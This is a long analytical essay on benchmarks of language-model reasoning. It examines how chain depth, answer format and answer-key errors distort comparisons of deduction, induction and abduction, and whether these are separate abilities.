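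Zhang and colleagues' results with a small model are some evidence that looping does more than add layers. When they made the model's top four layers share weights with its bottom four and ran the states through twice, the model learned to answer all four kinds of two-hop question, including those that ended in an unpracticed fact. Additional ordinary layers would still have to learn each fact separately, whereas a looped model can use on its second pass a fact it learned only as a single hop. It is hard to tell from outside whether this also explains Astra's results, because Astra and Sol probably differ in much more than looping.

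## Separating the length of a chain from the kind of inference in it

Researchers often list multi-hop reasoning beside deduction, induction and abduction, as if it were a fourth kind of inference. The argument that it isn't one goes like this:

1. Once someone supplies the facts, a two-hop factual question, such as which river runs through Mozart's birthplace, is a valid deduction.
2. A deduction of depth five is a five-hop problem, because each step needs the result of the one before.
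3. Induction and abduction need chains too. To check a rule, one has to apply it to each example and compare the results. To check a hypothesis, one has to derive the observation from it, which can take many steps.
4. So all three kinds of inference occur in long chains, and a multi-hop question needs no further kind of step.
5. So "multi-hop" describes the structure of a problem, whatever kinds of inference the problem contains.

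An induction from ten examples is longer than one from two, but no deeper, because the checks on different examples don't depend on each other. The depth comes from having to propose a rule before applying it, and from rules that take several steps to apply.

People who want a separate multi-hop score can reply that the fourth step leaves out two demands that aren't inferences: recalling that Mozart was born in Salzburg, and keeping "Salzburg" in mind while looking for its river. A one-step test of deduction misses both. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly labels deductions and recalled facts separately when sorting the parts of a chain of thought. The compositionality gap is evidence that these demands are real, since models often get both facts right and still get the two-hop question wrong. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang,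 Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites several studies in which models did much worse on long chains of problems they could solve individually.

This is a good reason to measure recall and chaining, but it doesn't make multi-hop reasoning a fourth kind of inference. Single-hop questions can measure recall alone. A five-step deduction also requires carrying results forward, even when the prompt contains every fact. The reply is therefore a reason to report accuracy at several depths for each kind of inference, and to score recall separately.

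A tester who doesn't separate the length of a chain from the kind of inference in it can easily draw the wrong conclusion about which kind is harder. Suppose a model gets each deductive step right 95% of the time and solves one-step abductions 70% of the time. It would get a ten-step deduction right 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, so deduction would look harder than abduction. With six steps, it would score 74% and deduction would look easier, even though its accuracy on each step is the same.

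### A grid of kind against depth

The remedy is a grid with a row for each kind of inference and a column for each depth, in which every question uses the same invented facts. For example:

> Pim, Rell and Suv are norps. Every norp is a velm. Every velm is a tosk. Every tosk is striped.

The table fills in the deduction row and the first column. In the lower two rows, depth means the number of steps needed to derive an observation from the answer. Each question would offer four statements to choose from, only one of them correct, to keep the format the same.

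| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Which statement follows? "Pim is a velm." | Which statement follows? "Pim is a tosk." | Which statement follows? "Pim is striped." |
| Induction | Delete "every norp is a velm" and add that Pim, Rell and Suv are velms. Which rule would account for this? "Every norp is a velm." | | |
| Abduction | Delete "Pim is a norp" and add that Pim is a velm. What would explain this? "Pim is a norp." | | |

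The first column is Peirce's bean example again, with the result, the rule and the case missing in turn.

The empty cells are harder to fill. For an abduction of depth three, we could delete "Pim is a norp" and add that Pim is striped. "Pim is a norp" explains the stripes in three steps, but "Pim is a tosk" explains them in one, so a model that writes its own answer can avoid the three-step chain. Induction has the same problem, because "every norp is striped" explains three striped norps without any of the other rules. Answer options prevent this if they leave out the short explanations, but the model then has to use deduction to work out what follows from each option.

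So even in a deep abduction question, most of the steps may be deductive. If only one of ten steps is abductive, the model in the example above scores 0.70 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 44%, compared with 60% for the ten-step deduction. The ratio is 0.74, the same as at depth one. If a real model's ratio changed with depth, the difficulty of chaining would depend on the kind of inference. Salimi and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They found that chain of thought helps when a model must reach an explanation through a chain of steps and often hurts when it proposes one freely.

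No study has filled the whole grid this way, but several have covered parts of it. *SLR* (2025) generates induction tasks of adjustable complexity, and in InAbHyD the height of the class tree sets the depth of induction and abduction tasks. Most of the work has been on deduction.

### Depth and length within deduction

Deeper questions usually come with more text, so a model may fail because it loses track of the facts. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tried to separate the effect of depth from the effect of text length. The model is given a small program in Prolog, a language made up of facts and rules, and has to say whether a given statement is provable. Half of the statements are, so guessing scores 50%.

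Depth ranges from 0, where the statement is one of the facts, to 22. Most of the eight models tested were near chance beyond depth 10, while GPT-5.5 still scored 67% at depth 20. (The Prolog interpreter solves even the largest program in half a second, so a model that could run code would have no trouble.) But the programs also grew as depth increased, from about 130 tokens to 62,000.

The researchers therefore asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. At depth 0, the models averaged 99% accuracy on short programs and 86% on these longer ones, so the extra text alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points. On the longer programs, accuracy fell another 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10, to 68%.

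Even this comparison doesn't isolate depth completely. A rule can have several conditions, each of which needs its own proof, so a deeper question also requires more steps in total. A model could fail because the longest path is too long or because there are too many short branches to check.

Wang and colleagues varied depth and the type of deductive step independently. In their test, ScaleLogic, the model must pick the one conclusion out of four that follows from the premises. Each of the other three has a proof of the same depth with one premise removed or altered, so a model can't find the right answer by looking for the only long argument. The simplest version has only "if–then" rules. Later versions add "and", then "not", then "or", and finally rules that apply to everyone.

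They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, by rewarding correct answers, and counted the training steps T it needed to reach 90% accuracy at depth D. In every version, the results closely followed

T ∝ D^γ

with γ rising from 1.05 for "if–then" rules to 2.60 for the full set. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest version and multiplied it by six in the richest one. Some of this may come from the number of steps again, because a rule with "and" in it has more than one premise to prove. Wang and colleagues report that the order of the five versions survived their checks for such confounds.

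These figures measure the training required, so they don't directly predict how much accuracy a trained model loses with depth. But if the training required for greater depth varies this much within deduction, one can't safely measure one row and one column of the grid and calculate the rest.

### Five depths in three logics

*Multi-LogiEval* (Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a grid with more than one kind of inference. Its 1,552 yes-or-no questions range from depth one to five in propositional, first-order and non-monotonic logic. First-order logic adds general rules about individuals to propositional logic. The non-monotonic questions use default rules, which allow exceptions, such as "employees at that office normally get free lunch". Reasoning from a default is defeasible, like induction and abduction, but it goes from a rule to a case, so it doesn't fit neatly into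 either of their rows.

The table shows the average percent accuracy of six models from spring 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4. All of them wrote out their reasoning.

| Logic | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | 85.4 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 55.8 | 43.0 |
| First-order | 83.2 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 51.4 | 33.0 |
| Non-monotonic | 35.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.8 |

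Accuracy falls with depth in the two classical logics but rises in the non-monotonic one. With three worked examples in the prompt, the classical scores fell less steeply, and the non-monotonic average still rose, from 51% to 61%. Patel and colleagues made the non-monotonic questions deeper by adding classical rules, and they suggest that these rules gave the models extra evidence and context.

A simpler explanation is that the deep non-monotonic questions don't require many inference steps. In the depth-five example, roses and lilies are plants that flower, and plants that flower normally produce seeds. Five more sentences connect cacti, orchids, lotuses and roses. The question is whether a lily produces seeds if a cactus can't survive in the desert. The answer, "yes", follows in one step from the default about flowering plants, and the cactus is irrelevant. The sentences about the other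 plants don't lead to a conclusion about the rose.

The labeled depth of some of the classical questions also overstates how much inference they require. Two of the three patterns at depth five count turning "A or B" into "B or A" as a step.

The mix of "yes" and "no" answers is a bigger problem. All three classical patterns at depth five have the answer "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would score 100%. The models scored 43% and 33%, so they usually said "no". For the non-monotonic questions, the chance scores that Patel and colleagues report imply that at least four-fifths of the answers at depth one are "yes". From depth three on, the questions come in pairs with opposite answers. A program that always said "no" would therefore score at most 20% at depth one and 50% from depth three on.

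A tendency to say "no" could thus produce much of both trends. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found such a tendency in much newer models, most of which answered "unprovable" more often as the proofs got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right about 91 of the 100 unprovable statements but only 3 of the 100 provable ones. Its score on a test at that depth would therefore depend heavily on how many of the statements were provable.

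Multi-LogiEval is therefore reasonable evidence that 2024 models were worse at recognizing valid conclusions when chains were longer. It provides no good evidence that depth affects defeasible reasoning differently, because its defeasible questions barely vary in depth.

### Labeling the steps of a scientific argument

Another approach is to have a model label the kind of inference used in each step of a long argument. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. The model receives an introduction and claims extracted from it and from the abstracts of the papers it cites. It has to arrange the claims into a tree that leads to the article's main research idea, adding unstated premises where necessary.

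Each step in the tree needs a matching pair of labels on its premises:

- Deduction combines a rule with a case.
- Induction combines a common pattern with one or more cases.
- Abduction combines a phenomenon with background knowledge.

A program checks the structure of the tree and gives the model one chance to repair it. Reasoning Edge Accuracy is the share of steps that have valid labels and a conclusion that follows. Three language models decide by majority vote whether the conclusion follows, and they agreed with human annotators more than 88% of the time. Entity Coverage is the share of the article's key concepts, typically eight to ten, that appear in the correct steps.

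None of the ten models did well on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 41.4% with its reasoning mode on, and covered 54.1% of the concepts. Claude Opus 4 had the highest coverage, 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were correct. GPT-4o came last on both, with 15.8% accuracy and 24.3% coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced the most correct steps per article, but still fewer than six. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

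Much of the difference in accuracy comes from the labels. Among steps with valid labels, GPT-4o got about 60% right, similar to most of the other models. Since only 15.8% of all its steps were correct, roughly three-quarters of all its steps must have failed on format alone. Li and colleagues take the format errors as a sign that models don't grasp the structure of the three kinds of inference. But GPT-4o may also have had trouble with the graph notation and the long list of requirements.

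Among the valid steps, the ten models averaged 62% on abduction, 56% on induction and 51% on deduction, and nine of them did worse on deduction than on abduction. A deduction has to meet a stricter standard, so these scores don't show that deduction was harder for the models. If a model labels a plausible guess "deduction", the judges should reject it, though they might have accepted the same guess as an abduction.

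The labels are questionable too. ARCHE's version of induction takes the common pattern as a premise, although induction is supposed to find the pattern. The appendix of *ARCHE* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, presents a tree about a crystal that cracks under light as a good example. One of the tree's "inductions" goes from the crystal's optical states and its cracking to the conclusion that it has both. That is deduction, since anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. The scheme has no separate label for joining two facts, so the model has to label such steps as one of the three kinds of inference.

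ARCHE also leaves the length of the chain up to the model. The average number of steps ranged from 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 20 for Grok 4, and the paper doesn't report accuracy by depth. Its results therefore can't show whether models handle abduction differently in a long chain than in a short one.

### What labels on written steps can settle

Labelling each step of an argument with its kind of inference helps in checking the argument, because different kinds need different checks. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a chain of thought as a series of typed steps and checks each one with a method chosen for its type. These checks can show that the written argument fails at a particular step, but not whether the model used that step to reach its answer.

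Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter. They had small models continue a solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often the models reached their original answer. In one geometry solution, a step about a possible error in the problem setup changed nothing. A later step about a possible error in the coordinates of point A raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Both steps would get the label "self-checking". Language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly.

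This method can underrate steps that a model would almost always write. In the three-step question about Pim, "Pim is a velm" might be essential to the answer and still get a low score, because the model would write it anyway when continuing from the point just before it. So a low score doesn't prove that the answer didn't depend on the step.

Written steps seem to matter more when the problem is hard. Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions had any important step on easier sets of math problems, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of a chain of thought to task difficulty. Labels are therefore probably least informative in the shallow columns of the grid, where a model may not need to write anything. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can sometimes do four or five hops without written steps, these could be most of the columns in current benchmarks.

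In deep chains, a model may give the right answer but cite the wrong fact to explain it. Labeling the kind of inference in such a step reveals little about how the model got the answer. When GPT-5.5 correctly called a statement unprovable at depth 22, its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of 84 cases. In another 21, the summary wrongly listed provable facts as missing. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning, so the summaries may have left out some correct explanations.

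Researchers can also look for the kinds of inference inside the model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B to tell whether a question was deductive, inductive or abductive. The probe was right 100% of the time, but each kind of question came from its own dataset, so it could have succeeded by recognizing the dataset.

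When the researchers removed the information about dataset, number of answer options and response length, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But each dataset contained exactly one kind of inference, so removing the information about dataset also removed the information about kind. Accuracy would have fallen to chance whether or not the model represents the three kinds differently, so the experiment doesn't show which is true. A grid of questions about the same norps and velms would be a better test, as long as the wording of the questions didn't reveal the kind of inference.

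## The same models tested on several kinds of inference

To find out which kind of inference is hardest for language models, several teams have given the same models questions of each kind. Their rankings contradict each other. Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LogiGLUE*, found that models did best at abduction, then deduction, then induction. Sheng, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models*, found the reverse order for GPT-4. On LogiEval, a set of exam questions that Liu and colleagues sorted by kind of inference, six of seven models did worst at deduction.

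These teams tested different models, but most of the disagreement comes from the questions.

### Which datasets count as induction

In an early comparison, Yejin Bang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten categories of reasoning in 2023. It averaged 63% and did better at deduction than at induction. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, then ran a larger comparison on fifteen existing datasets. The three early chat models they analyzed most closely did best at deduction, followed by abduction and then induction.

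Only two of the fifteen datasets, CLUTRR and bAbI-16, represent induction. CLUTRR consists of the family stories, and bAbI-16 has questions such as what color Greg is if Greg and Lily are swans and Lily is white. GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues added later, scored 91% on bAbI-16 and 33% on CLUTRR, so an average of the two scores would not reflect its performance on either dataset.

CLUTRR is also a test of deduction for a model that hasn't trained on it. If we move it to the deduction group, GPT-4 averages 70% on deduction and 91% on induction, and the ranking reverses. The same happens for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, but not for the small model Mistral.

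Even bAbI-16 isn't purely inductive, because the model has to infer a rule about swans and then apply it to Greg. Xu and colleagues use a question of the same form, about crows, as their example of "mixed-form" reasoning. Peng and colleagues list bAbI-16 under deduction, and they swap their examples of deduction and induction.

LogiGLUE, the collection of 24 datasets that Luo and colleagues assembled, has the same problem, since two of its four induction datasets are versions of CLUTRR. Its answer formats also differ, because all four induction datasets require the model to write its own answer, while two of the four abduction datasets supply the options. Models usually score higher when they choose an explanation than when they write one, so this difference would raise abduction scores relative to induction scores whatever the models' abilities.

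Xu and colleagues also graded explanations, which changed the order again. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered 93% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly, but only 29% with an explanation that was both correct and complete. On αNLI, the two-sentence stories, the drop for ChatGPT was only from 81% to 78%. Models did best at abduction when measured by how often a right answer came with a sound explanation. But an αNLI answer takes one sentence to justify, while an EntailmentBank answer can take several steps, so this comparison doesn't separate the kind of inference from its depth.

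### Taking out the knowledge

Xu and colleagues suspected that familiar content was distorting the scores, so they built NeuLR, a set of 3,000 questions with neutral content, 1,000 for each kind. These are the results in percent, with no worked example in the prompt and with one:

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-davinci-003, no example | 59.0 | 86.9 | 6.9 |
| Text-davinci-003, one example | 69.4 | 89.6 | 18.5 |
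| ChatGPT, no example | 85.2 | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| ChatGPT, one example | 69.1 | 68.6 | 6.7 |
| Bard, no example | 87.4 | 96.0 | 7.6 |
| Bard, one example | 93.1 | 92.6 | 9.5 |

Models now generally score highest on induction, which was their weakest kind of inference on the older datasets. ChatGPT is the exception, scoring only 15% on induction without an example. Adding a single example raised its induction score by 53 points and lowered its deduction score by 16. One worked example is unlikely to teach a model to generalize, so ChatGPT probably scored 15% because it misunderstood the question.

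Abduction scores are far below deduction and induction scores in every row. The questions use neutral content, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap, but they still differ in depth. The deduction questions all take two hops and the induction questions all take three, while the abduction questions take one to five. GPT-5.4 scores much higher on the same abduction questions, so the weakness has shrunk a great deal since 2023.

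Sheng and colleagues went further and used one task and one scoring rule for all three kinds. In their dataset, UniADILR, the model gets a statement and a jumble of sentences, 10 to 20 of them irrelevant, and has to pick out the ones that support the statement. Its selection must match the key exactly. Most of the questions use invented nouns. The kinds differ only in which member of Peirce's trio the model has to support:

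| Kind | Statement | Supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Sam is bright. | Every vumpus is bright. Sam is a vumpus. |
| Induction | Every vumpus is bright. | Sam is a vumpus. Sam is bright. |
| Abduction | Sam is a vumpus. | Every vumpus is bright. Sam is bright. |

GPT-4 scored 73.9% on induction, 55.1% on deduction and 11.9% on abduction. GPT-3.5's scores were much lower but fell in the same order (33.1%, 15.5% and 2.9%), while Llama-2-70B did slightly better at deduction than at induction. A crude word-matching program scored 16.7% on the invented-noun questions of all kinds combined, so GPT-4's abduction score is very low.

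This design controls format and knowledge well. However, the question already states the rule or hypothesis, so the model only has to identify what someone might have based it on and never has to generalize or produce an explanation.

The abduction scores may be low partly because the task requires a proof. "Every vumpus is bright" and "Sam is bright" don't prove that Sam is a vumpus, and a model that has learned to avoid this fallacy may look for other sentences. When Sheng and colleagues asked the models which kind of reasoning they had used, the GPT models mostly answered "deduction". This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 did best on the inductive questions, and one bright vumpus doesn't prove that all vumpuses are bright either.

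Sheng and colleagues suggest that the web text used to train models contains too little abductive reasoning. The abduction questions aren't hard to learn, though. A T5 model with 780 million parameters, small by current standards, got 100% on each kind of question after training on that kind.

### Checking claims and sitting exams

Two other comparisons use material that people wrote for other purposes, which makes the questions more realistic and the kinds harder to separate.

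*Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on RECV, a benchmark of 1,500 claims, each paired with evidence. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. Doctoral students labeled a pair deductive if the evidence was enough to settle whether the claim was true, and abductive if the evidence was only partial. The table gives the number of pairs and the average error rate in percent.

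| Source of the claims | Deductive pairs | Errors | Abductive pairs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 471 | 10.3 | 29 | 32.0 |
| Climate debate | 398 | 15.6 | 102 | 48.6 |
| Social media rumors | 464 | 20.1 | 36 | 44.7 |

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail at abduction. The gap is large in all three sources, but two of the abductive groups are very small. On the abductive climate pairs, the models did worse than a program that always answered "supported". That answer is correct for 88 of the 102 pairs, so the program would have a 14% error rate, compared with 49% for the models. The models must often have answered "refuted" when the annotators found the partial evidence good enough.

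In one RECV example, the claim is that Pluto's recent climate change is probably seasonal, and the evidence is about the seasons on Neptune. The expected answer is that the evidence supports the claim, because Pluto is near Neptune and probably similar. Someone could reasonably refuse to draw that conclusion, but the test has no option for "not enough evidence". The inference is also closer to an analogy than to abduction, since it doesn't explain an observation. RECV is therefore decent evidence that these models were warier of partial evidence than the annotators were, but it is a weak test of how well the models explain things.

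Writing an explanation first made the models warier still. GPT-4's error rate on the abductive climate pairs went from 20.6% to 47.1%.

The answer key is also sometimes wrong. One claim says that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and the evidence describes it as a Chinese university in Beijing. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues say that the evidence refutes this claim and present the models' answer, "supported", as a typical mistake. But China is such a state, so the models were right.

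LogiEval has far more questions than RECV and tests seven newer reasoning models, all from the first half of 2025. Their scores average 84% on abduction, 82% on induction and 76% on deduction, nearly the reverse of the order in RECV. As in RECV, the different kinds of inference appear in different question formats. The questions have between two and six options. Scores ranged from 52% to 73% on syllogisms and from 81% to 90% on argument analysis, which can involve finding what would strengthen a case. Liu and colleagues don't break the scores down by kind and format together, so the low deduction average may be due to a few difficult exam formats.

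The order also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues made a hard subset from the questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got wrong in at least two of three attempts. That subset contains 42% of the induction questions, 25% of the abduction questions and 22% of the deduction questions, so induction was the model's weakest kind of inference.

Some of the published LogiEval figures are inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 84% on the 1,214 induction questions, which means about 194 errors. On the 508 of those questions in the hard subset, it scored 36%, which means about 325 errors. Either its answers or the labels must have changed between the two runs. Small differences between kinds of inference in LogiEval are therefore not very reliable.

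### Pooling the scores

Salimi and colleagues pooled published results in their April 2026 survey to compare kinds of inference. They counted each combination of a model, a method and a dataset as one experiment. The median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction.

The figures are weak evidence for a ranking because they come from only three studies, all described above (UniADILR, RECV and Xu and colleagues' older datasets). RECV has no induction questions. Its deduction questions have two possible answers, and the models tested mostly got 80% to 90% of them right, which pulls the deduction median up. That median, 79.96% before rounding, is the score of three RECV runs on deductive claims from social media rumors.

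The induction median comes from UniADILR, bAbI-16 and CLUTRR. Guessing rarely works in UniADILR, and one of the models tested there, Llama-2-7B, averaged 3.3% on induction. Induction therefore ranks last when the results are pooled, even though it was GPT-4's best kind of inference in UniADILR, the only one of the three studies to test every kind in the same format.

Some of the pooled abduction scores are also suspect. Xu and colleagues report that four newer models, including GPT-4, scored between 28% and 39% on αNLI, while the older ChatGPT scored 81%. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. To score so far below that, a model would have to choose the wrong option consistently, so the scoring or the answer labels were probably faulty.

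Salimi and colleagues advise caution because few experiments have tested the same models with the same methods on several kinds of inference. The medians mostly reflect which datasets researchers happened to use.

### The same premises under two instructions

Abe and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They posted their study in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Their test uses Peirce's bean form and gives each model the same 216 pairs of premises twice, once to choose the conclusion that follows and once to choose the hypothesis that explains the observation. The models answer directly, without a chain of thought. The table gives the two strongest models' scores in percent. The last two columns cover only the problems where the correct answer isn't "neither", 108 for each kind of inference.

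| Model | Deduction | Abduction | Deduction, without "neither" | Abduction, without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 72.2 | 41.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 95.8 | 28.7 | 97.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 53.2 | 37.0 | 85.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 84.7 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 88.0 |

When given examples, GPT-4 scores 67 points higher on deduction than on abduction, while Llama-3-70B scores only 9 points higher. The gap between the two kinds of inference therefore depends heavily on which model is tested.

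The answer keys explain much of this. In all 108 abduction problems with the answer "neither", as in the earlier one about the white balls, one of the rejected options follows deductively from the premises. Without examples, GPT-4 chose that option in 103 of them. Abe and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 was treating abduction as deduction and reasonably concluded that it wasn't doing so completely. In the other 108 problems, where neither option follows deductively but one is a good explanation, it chose the explanation 90 times. GPT-4 apparently tended to choose an option that had to be true if there was one, and an explanation otherwise.

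Abe and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 tended to choose a negative hypothesis ("these shoes are not sold at the shop") when the premises contained "no" or "not". They suggest that the negative wording influenced the answer, as it does with people. But of GPT-4's 110 negative answers to such problems, 76 were valid deductions and another 25 were the expected explanations, which leaves nine that the wording might explain.

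The prompt gives the answer key some support, because it specifies that the observation follows from the rule and the hypothesis together. A careful reader could work out from this that the valid conclusion is the wrong choice. GPT-4 failed to follow that instruction, and still failed after seeing eight examples, four of which rejected a valid deduction. But this is a failure to follow the prompt's definition of "explain", which is different from being unable to find an explanation.

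If a pair of premises has an explanation, nothing follows from it, and if something does follow, the correct abduction answer is "neither". A model therefore has to change its answer between the two problems to get both right. With examples, Llama-3-70B's two scores add up to 160%, so it must have got both problems right for at least 60% of the pairs. GPT-4's scores add up to 124.5%, so its minimum is 24.5%.

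When the "neither" problems are left out, GPT-4's gap without examples shrinks from 31 points to 17, and Llama-3-70B with examples scores slightly higher on abduction. These columns favor models that never answer "neither", so they aren't a fair overall score, but they show how much of the difference depends on that one answer option. They don't show why adding examples reduced GPT-4's correct answers from 90 to 59 on the problems that have an explanation.

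### Why the rankings disagree

For each comparison, the table lists the kinds of inference from highest to lowest score and the other main differences between the tests.

| Comparison | Order | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, older datasets | Deduction, abduction, induction | Knowledge, format, depth |
| Xu and colleagues, NeuLR | Induction, deduction, abduction | Depth |
| Luo and colleagues | Abduction, deduction, induction | Format |
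| Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4 | Induction, deduction, abduction | Whether the "proof" is valid |
| Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues | Deduction, abduction | Completeness of the evidence |
| Liu and colleagues, average | Abduction, induction, deduction | Format, number of options |
| Abe and colleagues | Deduction, abduction | Whether the key rejects valid conclusions |

Each kind of inference ranks first in at least two of these comparisons and last in at least one. A fair test has to hold world knowledge, answer format, depth and the number of acceptable answers fixed, but the older datasets let all four vary. In Xu and colleagues' results, for instance, ChatGPT scored 81% when it chose between two explanations of a story and 22% when it had to write one. Both tasks count as abduction, yet the difference between their scores is bigger than most of the differences between kinds of inference.

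The models of 2023 were poor at formal abduction on both NeuLR and UniADILR, which remove most of the influence of knowledge. This finding doesn't extend to explaining everyday events, which the same generation did well, and GPT-5.4's score on NeuLR suggests that the finding is out of date even for formal problems.

Abe and colleagues' results also support the narrower claim that GPT-4 tended to deduce when it could, even when the question asked for an explanation. In UniADILR, the GPT models tended to call their own reasoning "deduction", which also supports this claim, though a model's description of its reasoning is weak evidence of how it reasoned.

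The effect of the prompt is harder to dismiss than any of the rankings, because it appears when the same model answers the same questions. Adding one example to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score on NeuLR's induction problems from 15% to 69%, and adding eight doubled Llama-3-70B's score on abduction. Gains this large from a few examples mean the original scores partly measured whether the model understood the task. A new comparison should give every model worked examples of each kind of inference, including examples of when to answer "neither", and report scores with and without them.

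## Whether the kinds of inference are separate abilities in language models

Even a perfectly fair ranking of deduction, induction and abduction would leave open whether they are separate abilities. Most children find three-digit sums harder than two-digit sums, but nobody treats these as two abilities, because children who are good at one are good at the other and practice at one helps with both. A separate test only needs its own questions and its own score. A separate ability calls for evidence of two other kinds:

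- Scores vary independently. Some models are good at deduction and bad at induction, and others are the reverse.
- Training is specific. Practice at deduction improves deduction, including on unfamiliar tasks, but leaves induction about where it was.

Differences in average accuracy between tests don't by themselves show that the tests measure separate abilities. If every model lost the same number of points when it had to write explanations instead of choosing them, both versions of the test would rank the models in the same order.

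### Finding abilities in a table of scores

The usual method for the first kind of evidence is factor analysis. It starts from the correlations between tests across many test-takers and looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce them. In the simplest version, test-taker j's score on test i is

xᵢⱼ = λᵢfⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where f is the test-taker's level on the factor, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and e covers luck and anything peculiar to that test. With standardized scores, two tests of the same factor correlate at λ₁λ₂. If they depend on two different factors, they correlate at λ₁λ₂φ, where φ is the correlation between the factors.

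Suppose many models take two deduction tests and two induction tests, and every test has a loading of 0.9. These invented correlations show what we would see in two cases:

| Pair of tests | One shared ability | Two abilities, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both deduction | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both induction | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One of each | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Only the last row differs, so a study has to include several tests of each kind and compare the correlations between tests of the same kind with those between tests of different kinds.

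Psychologists have studied whether people's mental abilities are separate for over a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies, which put general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and narrow abilities at the base. Carroll listed induction and deductive ("sequential") reasoning as two narrow abilities within fluid reasoning. In 2005, Oliver Wilhelm compared several ways of grouping reasoning tests and couldn't statistically separate the inductive tests from the deductive ones. Grouping the tests by content (words, numbers or figures) described people's scores better. Neither Carroll's scheme nor Wilhelm's has a separate factor for abduction.

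Language models learn very differently from people, so their abilities could divide differently. But Wilhelm's result is a reason for caution about testing deduction with sentences and induction with grids, because a difference between words and figures would look like a difference between kinds of inference.

### One large factor

Several studies have looked for factors in language models' scores. The first, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analyzed results from HELM, a large collection of tests, and found three factors, which it called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. It also found that training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modeling, as we would expect if these were separate abilities.

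Ryan Kearns writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first author, a cognitive scientist, labeled each of 34 existing HELM tasks with the ability it seemed to require. Some tasks labeled "inductive" ended up in the reasoning factor, and some labeled "deductive" ended up in the comprehension factor.

This is weak evidence that the two kinds are separate. One of the "inductive" tasks was BBQ, a test of social bias, and one of the "deductive" tasks was bAbI, which includes the questions about Greg the swan that other researchers use to test induction. The study had only 29 models, fewer than the number of tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards.

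David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models. According to Kearns, they tried to sort the tests into abilities from the theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on one general factor, which affected every test and explained about 66% of the variation in scores, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

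*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks, including tests of science, programming, mathematics and following instructions, and found that a single factor was enough to describe them. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and the factor explains 75% of the variation in scores (the average of the squared loadings). In people, the first factor typically explains 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer.

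This may mean that the three kinds of inference are three ways to test one ability, but it may also reflect the design of the ten benchmarks, which nobody built to separate kinds of inference. A hard science question may require recalling a fact, deducing a consequence and choosing the best explanation, yet the answer earns a single point. If every benchmark mixes the kinds in similar proportions, factor analysis can't distinguish them, even if they are completely separate abilities.

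Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, traces this problem to how people develop benchmarks. Psychologists usually first define what they want to measure, then write questions that depend on it. Benchmark designers tend to collect very many questions and hope they cover the ability, often without clearly defining it.

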